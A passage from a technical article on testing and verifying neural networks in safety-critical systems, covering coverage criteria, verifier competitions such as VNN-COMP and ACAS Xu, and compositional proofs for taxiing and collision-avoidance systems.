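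Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with a moderate or stronger correlation for five of the nine combinations. The correlation was at least 0.91 under every attack for one digit reader, but about zero for a large classifier of everyday photographs. The results also depended heavily on the upper limit that testers must set on surprise to exclude irrelevant inputs, and no guidance exists on where to set it. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the digit reader's correlations dropped to between −0.23 and 0.08.

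Other groups reached similar conclusions. Li and colleagues warned in 2019 that structural criteria for networks could be misleading, and *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the finding stated in its title. In 2020, Shenao Yan and colleagues found that higher coverage is not always associated with a better model. The same year, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and may even be associated with worse fault detection.

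These studies refute the claim that a test set with higher coverage contains more errors. But coverage of ordinary code was never meant to measure how many errors a test set contains. A test set can cover all of a program and find nothing wrong, or crash it after covering very little. A fairer trial would compare how many undiscovered faults remain in a network after a high-coverage test set and after a low-coverage one of the same size. That requires a collection of real faults in networks, and researchers do not yet have a comprehensive one.

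### NLC under re-examination

NLC seemed to answer many of the earlier complaints, and it beat the older criteria in its inventors' experiments. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute both the measure and the experiments in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Kim and a co-author, Yoo, helped invent a rival criterion, surprise adequacy, but readers can check most of the paper's objections by calculation.

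One objection to NLC is that it can fall when testers add a test. For example, adding (0.7, 0.5), which sets h1 and h2 to 0.2, to the four tests on the small network lowers NLC from about 0.025 to 0.020, even though the original four tests are still in the set. NLC drops because the new activations lie close to the average and reduce the spread. Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed ignoring any test that would lower the total, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks and two datasets, the gap between the highest and lowest totals ranged from 0.8% to 10.4% of the highest.

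NLC also has no known maximum in general, so a tester cannot tell when to stop. Adding the layers' scores together is also a problem, because layers with larger activations count for more. In every network Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total. They suggest reporting coverage for each layer separately.

Their criticism of the experiments also matters for later studies. Yuan and colleagues had ranked test sets in advance and checked which criteria agreed with the ranking. They assumed, for instance, that ordinary test images should score higher than images with small adversarial changes that did not alter the network's answers. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of an image classifier, imitating mistakes that developers make. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faults and the altered ones exposed 46. The difference is far too small to show that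 altered images are better, but the result undermines a ranking that assumes they are clearly worse.

Yuan and colleagues also assumed that 10,000 images made by adding noise to 100 originals must be less diverse than 10,000 separate photographs. Kim and colleagues compared the activations from the two kinds of set. When they picked the 100 originals at random, the noisy copies produced nearly the same distribution of activations as the full set of photographs. The difference was about 190 times larger when all 100 originals came from one cluster of similar images.

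### Language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. It tested six older criteria and a variant of NLC, 11 versions in all because several criteria had more than one setting. The models included BERT, T5 and Llama 2, and the largest had 7 billion parameters.

To separate the effect of errors from the effect of extra inputs, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The other had a change that made the model answer wrongly, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage detects errors, the copies that caused wrong answers should add clearly more coverage than the others.

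The harmful copies raised coverage hardly any more than the harmless ones. In models like BERT, the harmless copies raised boundary coverage by 19.3 percentage points and the harmful ones by 19.8. Ren and colleagues put the average advantage of erroneous inputs over noisy ones at 0.32%. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the criteria do respond to errors, but far too weakly to be useful for finding them. The method may hide part of the effect, because it averages each neuron's activation over all the words of a text, which would dilute a strong reaction to a single misspelt word.

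Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. For each of the 11 versions and three models, Ren and colleagues compared a varied set of texts with two sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample. Coverage ranked the three sets as expected in 26 of 33 cases, and in 18 of 22 when the models had to write text rather than classify it. They also compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases.

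The first result has the problem that Kim and colleagues identified, because Ren and colleagues took their ranking method from Yuan and colleagues. The second is more reliable because it depends on the texts' labels rather than on a guess about what counts as varied for a network. But half of it is easy to achieve, because scores on most of these criteria can't fall when a test set grows. Earlier work was less encouraging. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found that many criteria were insensitive to both functional diversity and defects.

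Coverage plausibly depends on the mix of categories in the tests, because inputs from different categories may share fewer active neurons than inputs from the same category. When Pei and colleagues compared pairs of handwritten digits, each image activated about 84 of a network's 268 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46.

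Defenders of coverage also argue that it can guide the generation of tests, even if it is weak as a score. *TensorFuzz* (2018) brought this technique, called coverage-guided fuzzing, from ordinary software to neural networks. A program randomly changes inputs. When a changed input reaches something new inside the network, the program keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Ren and colleagues tried this with 1,000 starting texts and 10,000 altered ones.

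| Guide | Altered texts that the model got wrong, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None, random changes only | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors, which could easily be chance. The three criteria together raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a relative increase of 29%, with only about four and a half minutes of computing. This is the study's best evidence in favour of coverage. But Ren and colleagues compared coverage only with blind mutation. Using the model's outputs to guide mutation, for instance by keeping texts that lowered its confidence in the right answer, might have worked as well without looking inside the model.

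### A coverage figure in a safety case

An assessor cannot turn coverage into a failure rate. None of these experiments provides a formula for converting 95% neuron coverage, for example, into the runway detector's target of 1 failure in 10,000 approaches. Tests that a program generates to raise coverage can bias an estimate of that rate, because they do not include conditions in the proportions found in flight. A developer who wants to both estimate the failure rate and find faults to repair needs a representative set of tests for the first task and a set chosen to expose faults for the second.

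Coverage can support a more modest claim, that one test set is more varied than another of the same size, provided the developer fixed the criterion and its settings in advance and reports each layer separately. It can also reveal gaps in the tests. Suppose some neurons in the runway detector respond strongly to many training images but to none of the 3,488 images kept back for certification. This needs explaining, just as unreached code does. The certification images come from nine flights, which may have missed a kind of weather or a type of runway that was common in training. An engineer could look up the requirement behind unreached lines of ordinary code, but for these neurons somebody would have to examine the images that activate them and work out what those images have in common.

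Finding no such gaps is much weaker evidence. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high coverage may mean only that the test images have the same biases as the training images. If no training image showed a snow-covered runway, the detector may have no neurons that respond specifically to snow. A test set without snow could then reach 100% coverage even though nobody had tested the detector on snow-covered runways.

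## Proofs computed from the weights

A test checks a requirement for only one input. The small network from the first section passed four well-chosen tests of the requirement that y never exceed 0.9, although about 5% of its possible inputs break it. Formal verification checks a whole region of inputs at once. A program called a verifier takes the weights, a region of inputs and a property the outputs should have. It either proves that the property holds for every input in the region, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

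### Three bounds on the small network

In the small network, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 + h2, with both inputs between 0 and 1. How large can y get?

The quickest method bounds each neuron separately. The sum inside h1 is at most 1, so h1 is at most 1, and the same goes for h2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2. This bound is true but much too high, because h1 reaches 1 only when x2 is 0 and h2 reaches 1 only when x2 is 1. Separate bounds don't account for both neurons depending on the same x2. In a deep network, the slack from one layer also passes into the next, so the bounds usually get looser with depth.

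An exact method goes through the on/off cases. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is an ordinary linear formula.

| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2·x1 − 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| Off | On | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls under one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.

There is a compromise between the two methods, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe in a survey of the field. Suppose the sum z inside a neuron can range from l, below zero, to u, above zero. The neuron's output then never rises above the straight line

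u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons, so h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. Adding these cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This bound is tighter than 2 because the lines bound each neuron in terms of the inputs.

To prove y ≤ 1, a verifier can start with the lines and split into cases only where they are too loose. It might split on h1 first. If h1 is off, y equals h2, which is at most 1, so that case is proved. If h1 is on, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier has to split on h2 as well. That makes three cases instead of four, and in larger networks this approach can avoid an enormous number of cases.

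Smaller regions are even easier. If the inputs stay within 0.1 of (0.9, 0.5), both neurons are always on, so no splitting is needed. The output is y = 2·x1 − 1 throughout the region and lies between 0.6 and 1. The amount of work therefore depends on how many neurons can switch within the region, as well as how many the network has.

### How hard the problem is

The number of on/off cases can double with each extra neuron, so an early collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

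Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no method is likely to avoid this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof. The problem is to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. The network's weights are fractions, and its neurons compute piecewise linear functions such as max(0, z). If the second list describes a violation, such as y ≥ 0.95, then "yes" means that a counterexample exists.

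A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues offered the counterexample as evidence, but did not show that it could always be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of which neurons are on and off, because fixing that list leaves a linear problem, which computers solve quickly. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as everything else in NP, so a method that always solved it quickly would lead to a fast solution for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

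The problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). It becomes tractable if the number of neurons that can switch stays below a fixed limit. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how long a proof about a particular runway detector will take to compute.

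### The main kinds of verifier

Reluplex, a tool built by Katz and colleagues, combines case splitting with solving linear constraints. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the sum inside a neuron and the neuron's output as two separate variables. As it searches for a counterexample, it lets their values be temporarily inconsistent and then corrects them. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only when necessary. Marabou is its successor.

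The tool α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It carries straight-line bounds like those above through every layer, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the result, and splits neurons where the bounds are still too loose. Graphics processors can handle many of the resulting cases at once.

Abstract interpretation passes a shape through the network, layer by layer. At each layer, the shape has to contain every combination of values that the neurons could take. A box is the simplest choice, and on the small network it gives y ≤ 2. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes, whose slanted sides can record that two neurons depend on the same input. If the final shape lies entirely within the safe outputs, the property holds. If part of it lies outside them, the tool can't yet determine whether any real output is unsafe, so it has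 to split the problem or stop. Many current tools combine these methods.

A verifier is sound if it never "proves" a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer when given enough time. Soundness matters more for safety, because an engineer can work around a missing answer but not a false proof that nobody has noticed.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated a large table of the best advice for each situation. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to imitate an early version of the table, because the networks need less memory. Each network takes five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

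Before Reluplex, specialised verifiers had handled networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, for example that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. Some queries took days and some never finished. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) later extended such proofs to a system combining five of the networks, the logic that switches between them and the aircraft's motion.

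The same networks are now a routine benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the 116-second limit per query, often in two or three seconds. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The table gives its results on five of the benchmarks.

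| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photograph classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
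| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Durand and colleagues' objection that proof tools cannot handle networks of realistic size is weaker now that the tools have been applied to VGG16, a full-size image classifier. But some of the VGG16 queries allowed a change to only one pixel, while others allowed changes to all 150,528. The transformers were harder to verify even though they have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, partly because they contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, z). The benchmark's designers had also removed the queries that a basic method could settle. These transformers are roughly 90,000 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter language model in the coverage experiments.

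Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it loses some accuracy. One competition network classifies 83.5% of its test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays right when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. When the developers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8 steps, it classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 queries remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

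The competition also allows a rough comparison with black-box testing, because one entrant, SobolBox, used only the networks' inputs and outputs. It spreads test points evenly over the region and then searches around the most extreme outputs. Of the violations that the verifiers found, SobolBox found all 12 on networks with two inputs, 42 of 47 on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and only 203 of 662 on text classifiers with 30 inputs. A simple gradient-guided search found all 662. These results suggest that black-box search finds most violations when there are few inputs and that gradient-guided search can find those it misses when there are more, but showing that no violation exists requires a verifier.

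### A collision-avoidance network that had already flown

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) used Marabou on another collision-avoidance network, which they say was flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. The network has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and it outputs a rate of turn. Its developers had no table of right answers. They trained it by trial and error in a simulator, penalising it whenever its aircraft came within 2,000 metres of the other one.

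The three researchers asked what the network does when the other aircraft is exactly 2,000 metres away. In some situations at that distance, no available turn can keep the aircraft from getting closer, because it can turn by at most 3 degrees a second. The researchers excluded these and looked for cases where a suitable turn would have kept the distance from shrinking, but the network chose a different one. They found such cases at every angle to the other aircraft that they tried. Cofer (2023) writes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the aircraft does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. The likely reason is that the simulator seldom produced these situations, so the network had little training on them.

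They also wrote down what a sensible pilot would do in six kinds of encounter, such as a head-on approach. The network violated these expectations in five. In the sixth, where the two aircraft fly side by side in the same direction and dangerously close, Marabou proved that the network always turns away.

These results are good evidence of gaps in the training but weaker evidence of danger in flight. Each counterexample is a single moment, and nobody showed that an aircraft steered by this network would ever reach that position. The test aircraft also had a backup planner. The researchers may not have needed the weights to find the fault. They found violations at every angle they tried, so a tester who had thought of placing the intruder at exactly 2,000 metres might have found some by sampling. Stating the property precisely was a large part of the achievement. However, no amount of sampling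 could have supplied the proof about side-by-side flight.

### Checking every input instead

If a network has only a finite number of possible inputs, a developer can try them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems, one horizontal and one vertical. They train networks to imitate each system's table of advice, run them on every entry, and store the correct advice wherever a network is wrong. In flight, the system checks the stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The advice then matches the table at every grid point however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network needs a larger store.

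| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |

The guarantee is convincing, but the memory saving is not. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 gigabytes or more that a table for the real ACAS X family needs. Their own systems are much smaller, with about 2.2 million points in the horizontal grid and 36.5 million in the vertical one. A plain list with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 and 35 megabytes respectively, less than the 4.8 and 223 megabytes of the two systems with networks. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better storage would cut the vertical system to about 20 megabytes, modestly smaller than the plain list.

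The guarantee doesn't apply directly between grid points. The system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point and gives that point's advice. An earlier version of the method, for ACAS Xu, did use verifiers. Its developers divided a reduced input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. Where the proof failed, they stored the table's answers. This approach covers the continuous space between the points, which testing points one at a time cannot do.

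Exhaustive checking needs a right answer for every input and few enough inputs to try. The full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each network. Camera images have far too many possible versions to check. Even a 10-by-10-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴¹. Where exhaustive checking is feasible, it is a black-box test that covers every input and doesn't require the weights.

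### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier can check a property only if it is written as a formula. This is possible for collision avoidance because the inputs are distances, speeds and angles. Cofer, who works at the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, would therefore start with networks that have only a few such inputs, each with a known range, and regards vision as the hardest case. Even with simple inputs, writing the formula may take some work. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Liu and colleagues had to derive a linear constraint by hand from the geometry of the encounter and fix one of the angles in each query.

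Nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when an image contains a runway, so researchers usually verify robustness instead. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and prove that the answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a small amount. If the runway developers did this for all 3,488 of their certification images, the proofs would cover only those images and altered versions of them within that limit.

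Small changes to pixels are also a poor stand-in for changes in the scene. When a cloud covers the sun or the aircraft descends 50 metres, nearly every pixel changes, many by a lot. One competition benchmark starts from camera movement instead. Its designers calculated the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the winning tool proved 93 of 100 cases and disproved 6. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Covering one metre of movement at that scale would take about 50,000 proofs for each scene.

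Another approach is to attach a network that generates the images. In one benchmark, a generator produces a picture of a car at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network, so the region has five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The property to prove is that the estimate is close to the distance requested. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such queries. The developers of the runway detector could do something similar with their two simulator settings, angle of descent and distance, and prove a result for every combination. The proof would hold for the generator's pictures, but testing would be needed to show whether they were faithful enough for it to hold for a real camera.

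### When the verifier is wrong

Most verification algorithms are designed for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Rounding can make the result of a long sum depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. A property that holds with no margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail when the network runs on the aircraft's hardware.

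The competition's organisers ran into this problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier rules let a counterexample miss the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" a looser version of it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has to satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the software and processor that run the network. PyRAT's developers say their tool allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also leave a margin by proving a stricter limit than the one required.

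Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one incorrect result, counting missing or invalid counterexamples. One unfinished tool gave 955 incorrect results, which its author attributes partly to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Of the more established tools, NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

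False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a claim that none exists usually stands until somebody finds one. In the competition, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, while the overall winner managed 123. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. SobolBox, which cannot prove anything, got full scores on two benchmarks by reporting that it had found no violation. Two other benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and the other hides counterexamples where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them.

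A better remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof, called a certificate, in a form that a separate program can check. For the small network, the table of four cases would be enough. A checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that each formula stays at or below 1, without relying on the program that produced the table. Such a checker can be much simpler than a verifier, though the certificate for a large network may contain a vast number of cases. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory certificates a longer-term goal for the competition. Checking a certificate would catch a bug in the verifier's reasoning but not a badly chosen property, and it would catch rounding errors only if the proof accounted for rounding.

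## Reasoning from the parts to the whole

Bounding the two neurons of the small network separately gave a limit for y that was twice its true maximum. True claims about parts can combine into a nearly useless claim about the whole if they leave out how the parts depend on each other.

### Contracts

A contract states what a part guarantees about its outputs, given certain assumptions about its inputs. For a system with two parts, the assume-guarantee rule splits a safety proof into two steps. The first is to prove that the system is safe if the second part satisfies its contract, and the second is to prove that this part does satisfy it.

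Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use an example simple enough to check by hand. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. At each time step a neural network receives the latest sensor reading of the car's distance from the centre line, s, and the one before it, s′. It outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The wind can shift by at most 1 per step, and a reading is wrong by at most 0.25. The network's contract is:

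if s and s′ both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then c is within 1.25 of s′ − 2s.

A verifier can prove this from the weights. The other half of the proof doesn't need the weights at all. When we put c into the equations of motion, the old position, velocity and wind cancel, which leaves

new position = d + w − 2e + e′

Here d is the gap between c and s′ − 2s, w is the shift in the wind, and e and e′ are the errors in the two readings. The car therefore stays within 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 units of the centre line, which keeps it on the road.

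The argument proceeds one step at a time to avoid circularity, since the contract applies only while the readings stay within 3.25, and they stay there only if the network has kept the car on the road. The car starts at the centre, so the contract applies at the first step. If the car is within 3 units after any step, the next reading is within 3.25, so the contract applies again. The guarantee has no time limit, whereas tools that automatically trace everything a system might do rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

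The sum also works as a budget, with 1 for the wind, 0.75 for the sensor and 1.25 for the network. A sensor twice as accurate would free another 0.375 for the network. If the developers retrain the network, they have to repeat only the network's half of the proof. The contract contains no condition about a road, so meeting it is not in itself a safety property. In the same way, Durand and colleagues can hold that safety belongs to the system and still use the system analysis to set a target for their detector.

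Daggitt and colleagues also proved that a network choosing drug doses never lets the drug's concentration in a patient's blood exceed a critical level. The proof treats the body as one well-mixed container and assumes that each dose comes after the previous one has peaked. It covers only patients with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees. The program that checks the final proof accepts the verifier's result about the network without checking it.

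When nobody can prove a contract, testers can estimate how often it holds. *ScenicProver* (2025) is a framework for doing this. It counts a run as satisfying a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If the assumption holds in 10% of runs and the guarantee fails in half of those, the contract holds in 95% of runs, even though the part fails half the time in the conditions it was built for. An assessor therefore also needs to know how often the assumption holds.

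A contract proof also covers only the interactions that someone has modelled. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call a system complex if its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the parts and their interactions alone. Their example is a self-driving car in heavy traffic, among human drivers and other manufacturers' automated cars. No single manufacturer can write the contracts for all these drivers and cars.

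### Cutting a network in two

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) applied the same rule inside a network. They looked for a pattern of on and off neurons in one hidden layer that could serve as the halfway point of a proof. The first half of the proof shows that every input in the region produces the pattern, and the second half shows that the pattern always leads to the right output. In the small network, when x1 is at most 0.2 and x2 is between 0.3 and 0.7, the sums inside both neurons are negative, so both neurons are off. Whenever both are off, y is 0.

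Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. A learning program searched 384,221 labelled inputs for patterns that went with the advice "clear of conflict", and the verifier Reluplex then tried to prove the two halves. For one property, proving both halves took seven minutes, against 31 for a direct proof. The direct method had failed to prove a second property in 12 hours. The pattern did not cover all of the property's region, so they split the region further and ran many proofs in parallel, the longest taking 2 hours and 10 minutes.

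Current verifiers settle most ACAS Xu queries in seconds, so the time saved matters less now. The pattern is also less informative than one might hope, because Gopinath and colleagues had to fix the state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons to complete the first proof. That describes almost the whole layer, and an engineer could hardly have written it in advance as a requirement.

Still, this kind of cut preserves the guarantee, because it divides the proof and leaves the network unchanged. The guarantee disappears if testing replaces one half of the proof. In another experiment, Gopinath and colleagues let a digit-recognition network stop early whenever it reached a pattern that had nearly always predicted the answer on a set of test images. This reduced running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, which raised the number of errors per 10,000 images from 57 to 97, an increase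 of 70%.

### Splitting a network into modules

In 2020 Pan and Rajan proposed splitting a trained classifier into modules, one for each class, which developers could reuse or replace like modules in ordinary software. Researchers have mostly judged such splits by whether they preserve test accuracy. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) object that two equally accurate classifiers can still classify borderline inputs differently.

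Their own method makes a module for each class by switching off half of the original network's neurons, then uses the answer from the module with the highest score. They test the modules on the 20% of inputs where the original network's decision was closest. The modules pass if their combined answer differs from the original network's on at most 10% of these inputs and no two modules overlap by more than 50%. The table shows the results for a small version of BERT, a language network.

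| Task and method | Disagreement on close decisions | Largest overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories | 5.2% | 36% | Yes |
| Sorting news stories into 4 categories | 21.3% | 40% | No |
| Encyclopaedia entries, with an older pruning method | 1.0% | 99% | No |

The older method agreed most closely with the original network, but only because its 14 modules were nearly identical to one another. Two kinds of image classifier failed in every configuration because their modules could be separate or faithful to the original, but not both. Lee and colleagues conclude that a network's design determines whether it will split into modules. Their results don't quite show this, since the same BERT design passed on one task and failed on the other.

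Even the successful split does not match the original network closely enough for a safety argument. Disagreement on 5.2% of the closest fifth of inputs means disagreement on at least 1% of all inputs, or 100 in 10,000, while the runway detector may fail only once in 10,000 approaches. A proof about the modules would not apply to the original network, though it would be valid if the developer deployed the modules instead. The modules also do not work well individually. The worst one disagreed with the original on 51% of its close decisions, and the combination did well because the other modules compensated.

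### A taxiing aircraft and its camera

Contracts are easier to write where the network meets the rest of the system, because the quantities there usually have names and units. Boeing's experimental taxiing system is the most thoroughly studied case. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line from a camera image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

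In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network in their model with a table of probabilities, because nobody can write a formula for every image of a taxiway. To fill the table, they ran the network, TaxiNet, on 11,108 images with known positions and sorted the positions and estimates into bands. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network reported this correctly 67.5% of the time, and reported a left heading 30.4% of the time and a right heading 2.1%. A probabilistic model checker then combined the table with models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. The table's size doesn't depend on the size of the network, and making it requires only black-box access.

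This convenience depends on the strong assumptions that the images represent the conditions of use and that those conditions do not change. The model also draws each estimate from the table independently of earlier errors, although a real network that misreads one image of a dark taxiway will probably misread the next one too.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured the effect of lighting by sorting the images into bright and dark sets and making a table for each. TaxiNet estimated the heading band correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance that an aircraft would stray too far within 40 steps, assuming that at least 90% of the time it starts on the line and pointing straight.

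| Lighting | Chance of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled in one table | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright trip and little more than half the right figure for a dark one. Separate tables for bright and dark trips fix this, but only because someone identified lighting as a factor. Wet surfaces or faded paint would need their own tables.

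Rare errors are another weak point. TaxiNet did not report a position on the left for any of the 629 images taken from the far right of the taxiway. By the 3/p rule, such errors could still occur in about 0.5% of cases, even if the images were independent. When Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, they left out any error that had not appeared in the data, which treats it as impossible. Their calculation also could not get past four steps within two hours. Later work builds the uncertainty into the table. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces each probability with a range, and *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) proves that its tables for an emergency braking system err on the safe side with high probability. Using a wider range accounts for the small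 number of images but does not correct for images taken in the wrong conditions.

### Assuming the worst about the network

Much the same team also tried the opposite approach in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). They used no data about TaxiNet, allowed its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and asked which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe. An algorithm worked backwards from the unsafe states of the controller and aircraft to find the least demanding condition that any network would have to meet.

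The condition is looser than requiring a correct estimate. With three bands for position and three for heading, the network has nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, it has to turn left at once. Three of the nine estimates make the controller do that, one correct and two wrong but harmless. Boeing has used conditions like this to help write requirements for the network. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a report for NASA by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), calls for evidence that the trained network is robust and that the component does not contribute to failures of the aircraft. It leaves open which wrong outputs would contribute, and the derived conditions identify those outputs.

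The assume-guarantee rule now requires a proof that TaxiNet always meets the condition. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible, so they turn the condition into a monitor that checks the estimates and stops the system when their sequence is no longer safe. A 99-state model of the controller and aircraft needs a monitor with only seven states, and a 92,709-state model needs one with 301.

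In the model, an aircraft with this monitor never leaves the taxiway, however bad the network is. But as the run gets longer, the chance that the monitor has stopped the aircraft approaches 100%. It rises more slowly if the network is more accurate. This trade-off is worthwhile on a taxiway, where an aircraft can stop and wait. An aircraft about to land cannot stop, so its monitor needs a safe alternative to switch to.

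A perception contract is a compromise between the statistical and worst-case approaches. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), it gives a set of possible estimates for each true state. The set must include the estimates the network actually produces, at least in some stated part of the environment, and be narrow enough that the system stays safe with any estimate in the set. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. They can prove that the system is safe for every estimate in the set, but the evidence that the set covers the network's actual behavior is limited by the quality of the data.

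### How much a second check is worth

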